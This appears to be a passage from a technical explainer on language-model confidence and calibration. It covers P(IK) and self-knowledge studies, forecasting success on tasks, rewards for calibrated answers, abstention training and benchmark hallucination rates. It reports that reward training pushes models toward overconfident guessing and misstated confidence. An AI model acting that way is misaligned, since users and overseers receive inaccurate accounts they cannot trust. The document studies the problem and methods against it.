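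In newer work, larger or more capable models are not consistently better at checking their own answers. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared four open models, from about 3 to 120 billion parameters, with one frontier model and found no systematic relation between size and ranking quality. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved fewer problems in a maths test than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (63.9% against 89.6%) but was slightly more accurate at judging its own solutions (60.6% against 58.1%). Kadavath and colleagues compared sizes within one family of base models, which may be why they found a clearer trend.

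### P(IK)

P(True) needs an answer to judge. P(IK) depends only on the question, so a system could use it to pass a question on before spending anything on an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained it as follows. For each question, the model wrote 30 answers at a sampling temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The researchers added a new output to the model, separate from the one that predicts tokens, and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the labels from the last token of the question. With $k$ right answers out of 30, the average log loss for a prediction $p$ is

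$$-\frac{k}{30}\ln p - \frac{30-k}{30}\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = k/30$. The target is therefore the model's own success rate, about 0.67 in the example. A high success rate doesn't always mean knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked for a composite number up to 100 would be right about three times in four by picking a number at random.

They had also tried training the model to state the figure in words, as a multiple of 10%. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would then adapt the model to new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains.

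P(IK) was very well calibrated when trained and tested on trivia. Generalizing to other tasks was a harder test. The table compares the largest model when trained on TriviaQA alone and when trained on the first four tasks listed. AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model answers correctly in more than half its samples from the rest.

| Tested on | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier: trivia only | Brier: four tasks |
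| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Trivia training carried over best to arithmetic, where P(IK) ranked questions very well but gave poor probabilities. On LAMBADA the scores were far too low almost everywhere, and the Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on all four tasks fixed most of these problems. It also raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, which shows that varied training helps on unfamiliar problems too, since GSM8K was in neither training set. However, P(IK) on GSM8K went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

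P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions had come without source material. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It gave 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

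On GSM8K, P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution as a hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, though less than good hints did, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A good P(IK) score doesn't prove that the model has special insight into itself. A model could pass most of these tests by estimating how hard a question is for anyone, since obscure trivia is generally hard and a question with its answer printed above it is easy. Fine-tuning also gives the model a record of its own successes and failures, but an outsider could learn from the same record that, for example, the model is good at geography and bad at sport. A model has privileged access only if it has information about whether it will succeed that an outsider with the same questions and record couldn't get.

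Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design. They pretrained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of the same dataset mixed with a larger body of lower-quality web text. Most trivia questions were easy for both or hard for both, so the researchers looked at the ones that only one model got right.

| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
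| --- | --- | --- |
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to its own group of questions. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same group, so P(IK) also reflects something specific to the model. The effect is small, since the averages differ by only about 0.06 and the scores overlap heavily.

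Each model had trained on its own results, so the experiment can't show whether the models relied on privileged access or on what they had learned from those results. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned each model once on A's results and once on B's.

| AUROC | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

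If models have privileged access to themselves, each should predict itself better than the other model does. Only B did. The results are consistent with each model having an advantage of about 0.013 when predicting itself and B also being better in general by the same amount, but with only one pair of models, other explanations are possible.

### Later tests of privileged access

The standard test is now to compare a model with an informed outsider. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with access to its own internal state should report on that state better than another model with the same external information.

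Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions were accurate 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so two predictors with no information could have scored about the same by always predicting success. When the predictors could also see the model's answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen knowing more of the right answers.

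Their stronger evidence is that a record of successes and failures transfers between models. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and had it judge answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama-3.1-8B's own record. Untrained P(True) had an AUROC of 0.807 and an ECE of 0.219, compared with an ECE of 0.023 for the trained judge.

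Models can also look alike in these tests because they fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, to predict from the question whether a given model would answer correctly. Across all the questions, a probe on another model's hidden states usually did as well as one on the model's own.

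Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed, much like the comparison of A and B. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own states was now better for every model and dataset, though it closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUROC. On maths problems it had no advantage. A plausible explanation is that which facts a model remembers depends on its training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

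There may simply be little to know about oneself here. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much of the variation in a model's behaviour the other models' behaviour fails to explain, after allowing for measurement noise. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the others', and $c$ is the highest correlation the noise permits, this share is

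$$1 - (r/c)^2.$$

For accuracy across subjects, the figure was only about 0.04, which means that models largely agree on which subjects are hard. When a model saw the exact questions and predicted its own success rates, its predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.43. When it was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.40. Using the other models' average results as the prediction, without asking the model anything, gave a correlation of 0.83.

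Results on other kinds of self-prediction are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own replies, but neither predicted the changes in its own replies better than the other model did after training on the same data. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger.

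Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, warn that apparent introspection can come from the prompt. In an earlier experiment, models had to predict how strongly a fact they had memorised would hold up internally against a false statement in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital of France. Llama-3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the input codes for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues add that even privileged access wouldn't prove introspection in the full sense, because a crude rule can respond to a model's internal state without representing it.

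A confidence score doesn't need to meet that standard. If the questions that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others too, a developer loses little by having a different model predict which questions the first will get wrong, and gains if the other model is stronger. The evidence for making these predictions by looking inside the model itself is better for factual recall than for maths.

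### Forecasting success on harder tasks

Recent models can attempt work that takes hours, so predicting success before starting is more useful than it was for trivia questions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where they were less overconfident and ranked tasks more accurately.

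In another experiment, models chose whether to accept each of nine contracts offered in series, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failure. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose although it got no better at ranking tasks by how likely it was to solve them. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so they lost money because those estimates were too high.

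Barkan and colleagues gave ten models software problems that take many steps and asked them to estimate their chances of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their chances at the end than at the start.

Models from 2026 are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested models on command-line tasks, GLM-5.2's average forecast was 13 percentage points above its actual success rate, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's was 38 points above. On a harder set of tasks, the models' forecasts fell, but by less than their success rates did.

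In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict which research mathematics problems it would solve. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. The researchers removed eight that had already been solved and five that were badly worded. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

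| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's forecasts averaged 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. As probabilities, the forecasts were much worse than always stating the overall success rate, with a Brier score of 0.351 against 0.093. Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the selection, because choosing problems by their estimated chance of success favours those whose chances the model overestimates.

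The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the standard error of that AUROC is around 0.1, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the solved problems shared a method. Still, a mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with the problems that had the highest forecasts.

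### Training a model to solve or delegate

Yang and colleagues trained models to make this forecast by choosing whether to solve a question or delegate it, a skill they call capability self-assessment. To determine the correct choice for each training question, they had the original model attempt it five times. Solving was correct if the model succeeded at least once on a maths question, or at least three times on a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier.

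This training can change the ability the model is supposed to assess. After supervised fine-tuning on the bare labels "solve" and "delegate", models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. They kept about 83% to 90% when the training data included a written reason before each label. Reinforcement learning preserved performance best, at about 100% of the original on average. In this method, the model wrote a short analysis and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The set of questions the model could solve also barely changed. About 4.5% of the labels differed after training, less than the 5.4% expected from sampling noise alone.

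The researchers scored the decisions with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate" so that a model can't do well by always making the same choice. For Qwen3-4B on maths, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.80. The maths questions came from three sources of very different difficulty, so a model could do well just by recognising the source. When the researchers shuffled the decisions among questions from the same source, the six models' scores fell by 3 to 10 points. Most of the score therefore comes from telling easy sources from hard ones, and a smaller part from judging individual questions.

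The skill carried over to new material. On separate olympiad-level maths problems, Qwen3-4B attempted 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest. Without the training, Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B attempted all 722 programming problems. Training only on maths or science raised their best macro F1 scores on these problems from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B.

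Yang and colleagues also checked whether the decisions reflected the model's own ability or the general difficulty of the problems. The model and an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, each attempted every programming problem 32 times. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, the decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate. With the model's own success rate held constant, their correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. But a single other model is an imperfect measure of general difficulty, so some of the apparent self-knowledge may be difficulty that OLMoE's results don't capture. The decisions could also rest on a record learned in training rather than on privileged access.

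That distinction makes no practical difference when the aim is to pass questions on to a stronger model. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the maths questions correctly, and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B answered 86%. Overall accuracy was 80% when the trained small model chose which questions to pass on, and 72% when the same number were chosen at random. Each decision took about 0.4 seconds and 150 tokens.

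## How post-training changes confidence, and training for calibrated answers

Yang and colleagues' small models learned to judge their own ability because the reward depended on that judgement. In most post-training, the reward depends only on the reply, and the model's confidence can come to differ greatly from its accuracy.

### What a reward does to probabilities

Take a group of similar questions with two possible answers, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Pretraining minimises log loss, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it picks A with probability $a$, its expected reward is

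$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a,$$

which is highest at $a = 1$. A model that maximises this reward always answers A, so its probability for A is 100% on questions where A is right 60% of the time.

In training on human feedback, the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such training rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $a$, $r(a)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

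$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

A weaker penalty puts more probability on the answers with the highest reward. If the reward increased linearly with $\ln \pi_0(a)$, training would multiply all the logits by the same constant, and temperature scaling could undo it exactly.

Something like this may have happened in an early Anthropic model. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated, but a single temperature, $T = 2.5$, largely corrected the problem. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86.

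OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning it was clearly less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the comparison.

### After reinforcement learning on checked answers

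Newer measurements of models trained with rewards for answers a program can check are mixed. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, then asked it to state its confidence with each answer. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

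When a model is overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. The base model's average confidence must therefore have been about 0.93 both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, and after training it was close to 1.00 on both. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, much more than confidence did. On the other datasets accuracy barely changed, so the increase in confidence raised ECE. The lower ECE on HotpotQA doesn't indicate better self-assessment, because AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50 in both cases, which means that stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

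*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through training on maths problems and tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Average confidence rose during training, and PCE, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. With so few problems, a change of that size is weak evidence by itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was poor both before and after such training. Pretraining may leave a model's probabilities over answers well calibrated, but it doesn't teach the model to state its confidence as a sensible percentage.

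The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were better calibrated than the chat models. This seems to contradict theAI pattern above, but the two groups differed in much more than the reward. Comparisons that start from a single model and train it only for correct answers give better evidence of the reward's effect, and in these the model mostly becomes overconfident.

According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), refusal rates often collapse after this training, and models give assertive answers to questions they used to decline.

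### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues give a general account of why models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, when they could admit that they don't know. One part of the account covers pretraining, and the other covers what comes after.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an early version of this result. Calibration doesn't prevent such errors. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday can be calibrated by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, but any date it draws will almost certainly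 be wrong.

Post-training could teach a model to reply "I don't know", but under right-or-wrong grading that reply scores zero, while a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average. If two models have learned the same facts, one that always guesses when unsure will rank higher than one that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

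"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Without a stated target, a cautious model and a bold one could each be best, depending on the penalty. The paper recommends making this change to the best-known existing tests. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but a developer whose model does well on them may still rank lower on the many leaderboards that reward guessing.

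Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, not in all language models as other writers have claimed. A system that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude, because errors differ in seriousness and people also express doubt by hedging or leaving out details. They still prefer it to a scheme with no option for admitting ignorance.

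A harder objection is that benchmark scores are not training rewards. The argument proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers trying to raise those scores. The collapse in refusals after training on checked answers is better evidence, because the right-or-wrong mark is the reward in that training. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A right-or-wrong grader gives a guessed date the same mark whether the model says it is 10% sure or certain. Penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing, but training a model to state accurate percentages takes a reward that depends on the percentage it states.

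### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues use such a reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and if $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The reward is correctness minus the Brier score for the answer. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence gets −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 gets −0.01.

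Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is never positive and is zero only at $q = p$, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model states the true probability, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.25. Claiming certainty about the 70% answer lowers its average reward to 0.40.

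Without the correctness term, the expected reward for an honest answer would be $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could then get the maximum reward by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, allowed this. Replacing the Brier score with log loss brings the problem back even with the correctness term, because log loss has no upper limit. The expected reward for an honest answer would then be $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is below zero when $p$ is less than about 0.65. In those cases, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a higher reward.

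The combined reward doesn't discourage guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.01, slightly more than an answer that is sure to be wrong. But the guess comes with a stated confidence of 10%, which a system can use to withhold the guess.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer. They also tested a separate classifier, another full copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. "Other" below is the average over six datasets not used in training:

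| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
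| Combined reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It was also the best method on the other datasets, although its ECE of 0.21 there is still high. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, which corresponds to a skill score of only about 0.1, so the stated confidence is well calibrated but not very informative. The plain token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better (0.72 against 0.69). They were badly overconfident because the model usually reaches an answer while reasoning and then gives it near-certain probability when writing it down. Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled answers might have fixed much of that overconfidence with less compute, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

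The trained model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward, not the analysis.

In a second experiment, on maths, the combined reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier did just as well on ECE and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning raised the combined reward's AUROC to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

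*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that a supervised warm-up before confidence training improved average ECE and AUROC for all five training methods tested and raised average accuracy by more than a point. By itself, the warm-up cut ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on data similar to the training data, but it lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61 on other data. Supervised examples seem to correct the range of confidence values a model gives more than they improve its ability to tell which answers are right.

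Researchers still disagree about how much this kind of training lowers accuracy. The derivation above shows that the best possible model loses no accuracy, but it doesn't cover how training produces such a model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B. One possible reason is that, at a stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns only $2q$ more than a wrong one. If the model correctly reports 10% confidence on a hard problem, the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward, so the model learns less from a rare success. Algorithms that rescale the rewards for each question would partly offset this effect.

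*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead gives more weight to answers whose outcome disagrees with the model's confidence, such as an unexpected success. It also replaces the written percentage with a confidence computed directly from the model, because sampling a number as text adds noise to the training. In its tests on maths and code, this gave better accuracy and calibration than the alternatives. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness-minus-Brier reward and adds a confidence signal from the reasoning.

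### Training a model to abstain

A model can also learn to withhold answers without stating a confidence score. In supervised training, developers test the model on the training questions and use "I don't know" as the target answer for those it gets wrong. In reinforcement learning, they score abstention directly. TruthRL, a 2026 method, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

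Two other methods train models to improve the trade-off between coverage and risk. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* introduces SelectLLM, which builds selective prediction into fine-tuning. It improved abstention on trivia, common-sense and medical questions while keeping accuracy high. Luo and colleagues use reinforcement learning to reduce the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Their method achieved a better trade-off than several alternatives, including on tasks it wasn't trained on. Because it improves the whole curve, a user can still choose the cutoff after training.

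A model that has learned when to say "I don't know" has only one level of coverage (the share of questions it answers), so it is hard to compare with a confidence threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random also lowers the share of questions a model gets wrong. They therefore set the threshold so that both systems answer the same number of questions, and compare error rates on the answered questions.

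At equal coverage, an abstaining system can have fewer errors for two reasons. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. If training had also turned four of those errors into correct answers, the risk would be 17%, even though the model was no better at choosing what to withhold. In general, for coverage $k$ and an original error rate $r_0$,

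$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{k} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-k}{k}\, G_{\text{dis}},$$

where $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. In the example, $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.8 throughout and $G_{\text{ans}}$ goes from 0 to 0.057.

TruthRL had a lower average risk than thresholding on the same starting model, across three models and three sets of factual questions. The starting model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for thresholding on token probabilities, but 84.6% for thresholding on semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by an average of 5.1 percentage points.

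Zhang and colleagues then trained the starting model only for accuracy and applied a threshold to its confidence, which a probe estimated from hidden states. Average risk was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL and 8 to 9 points lower than with two other abstention methods. The lead over TruthRL was narrow, and the thresholded model did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, and the researchers had to refit the probe afterwards, which requires labelled answers. The practical advantage of a threshold is that an operator can move it at any time, while TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with a different reward for abstaining. At least for short factual questions, there is little reason to train abstention into the model if a good confidence score is available.

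### Announcing the scoring in the prompt

Users who can't train a model can describe a scoring scheme in the prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a stated confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess, which shows whether the model had been right to abstain.

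Each method's score was the share of would-be wrong answers it withheld minus the share of would-be right ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the prompt's average score over three models was 28.7% higher than that of the best thresholding method at the same coverage. The prompt did slightly worse on GPT-5 mini, withholding 64% of wrong answers and 19% of right ones, while a threshold on stated confidence withheld 66% and 18%. The prompt still improved that model's calibration, cutting ECE over all questions from 0.17 to 0.10.

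Only telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable results. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and the small model Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. In tests of the separate parts of the prompt, the points for abstaining had the largest effect, and asking the models to state their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

### How often current models guess

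At least one widely used test now penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Correct answers add to a model's score, wrong ones subtract from it, and declining to answer does neither. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason for the penalty as Kalai and colleagues: grading without penalties encourages models to attempt every question.

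The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all replies that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. These results are from October and November 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Wrong answers among replies that weren't correct |
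| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the one for Opus comes from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because the company removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

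The rate doesn't measure calibration, because the test doesn't compare confidence scores with accuracy. A model could guess on every question it lacks the knowledge to answer, accurately give each guess a 10% chance of being correct, and have a rate of 100%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

The rate also doesn't measure how often a user will get a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its rate is 100%, because all ten of its failures were wrong answers, but only 10% of its answers are wrong. Another model answers 20 of the questions, gets ten right and declines the other 80. Its rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%, but half of its answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score and the highest accuracy, 53%, but also a hallucination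 rate of 88%.

Coverage and selective risk are more useful, and both can be calculated from the published figures if the overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, so it would have answered about 63% of the questions, with 7% of those answers wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, so it would have answered about 83%, with 21% wrong. Opus got more questions right, about 65% against 59%, but made nearly four times as many errors. We can't tell from this which model is better at recognising its own mistakes, because Opus might be just as reliable as Carbon if it answered only the 63% of questions it was most confident about.

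## Choosing when to answer and when to abstain

Opus answers a larger share of questions than Carbon, which suits users who can easily catch a wrong answer, while Carbon's lower coverage suits users who can't. The right threshold for answering depends on how harmful errors are and how much labelled evidence there is that the accepted answers are reliable.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$, which is above zero when

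$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose a benchmark penalty that is the same rule solved for the penalty, $c$. One of their suggested settings pairs a target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but a target of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 2/3.

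Abstaining is rarely worth exactly zero, because passing a question to a person takes time but may produce a correct answer. If abstaining is worth $a$ points, the confidence threshold for answering becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$.

In the earlier example of a hundred answers, the model gave confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and was right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. These are the results when an error costs 2 points:

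| Confidence levels answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.95 and 0.75 | 58 | 22 | 80% | 0.275 | 14 |
| All | 66 | 34 | 100% | 0.34 | −2 |

The threshold for answering is 2/3. Using the raw confidences, the system answers the questions in the top two levels and scores 14. After recalibration the levels are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, so it answers only those in the top level and scores 20. The thirty questions in the middle level had a raw confidence of 0.75, which is above the threshold, but answering them loses an average of 0.2 points each.

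Recalibration didn't change the order of the answers, so a user who picks a point on the risk-coverage curve by its coverage gets the same answers with raw or corrected confidences. The rule that sets the threshold from the error penalty $c$ needs calibration, because it compares the confidence with a number that doesn't come from the data. A user with labelled answers could instead try each threshold and keep the one that earns the most points, but would have to repeat the search whenever the penalty changed. The corrected confidences work for any $c$. If an error loses only 1 point, the system answers 80 questions and scores 36 with the corrected confidences, but answers every question and scores 32 with the raw ones.

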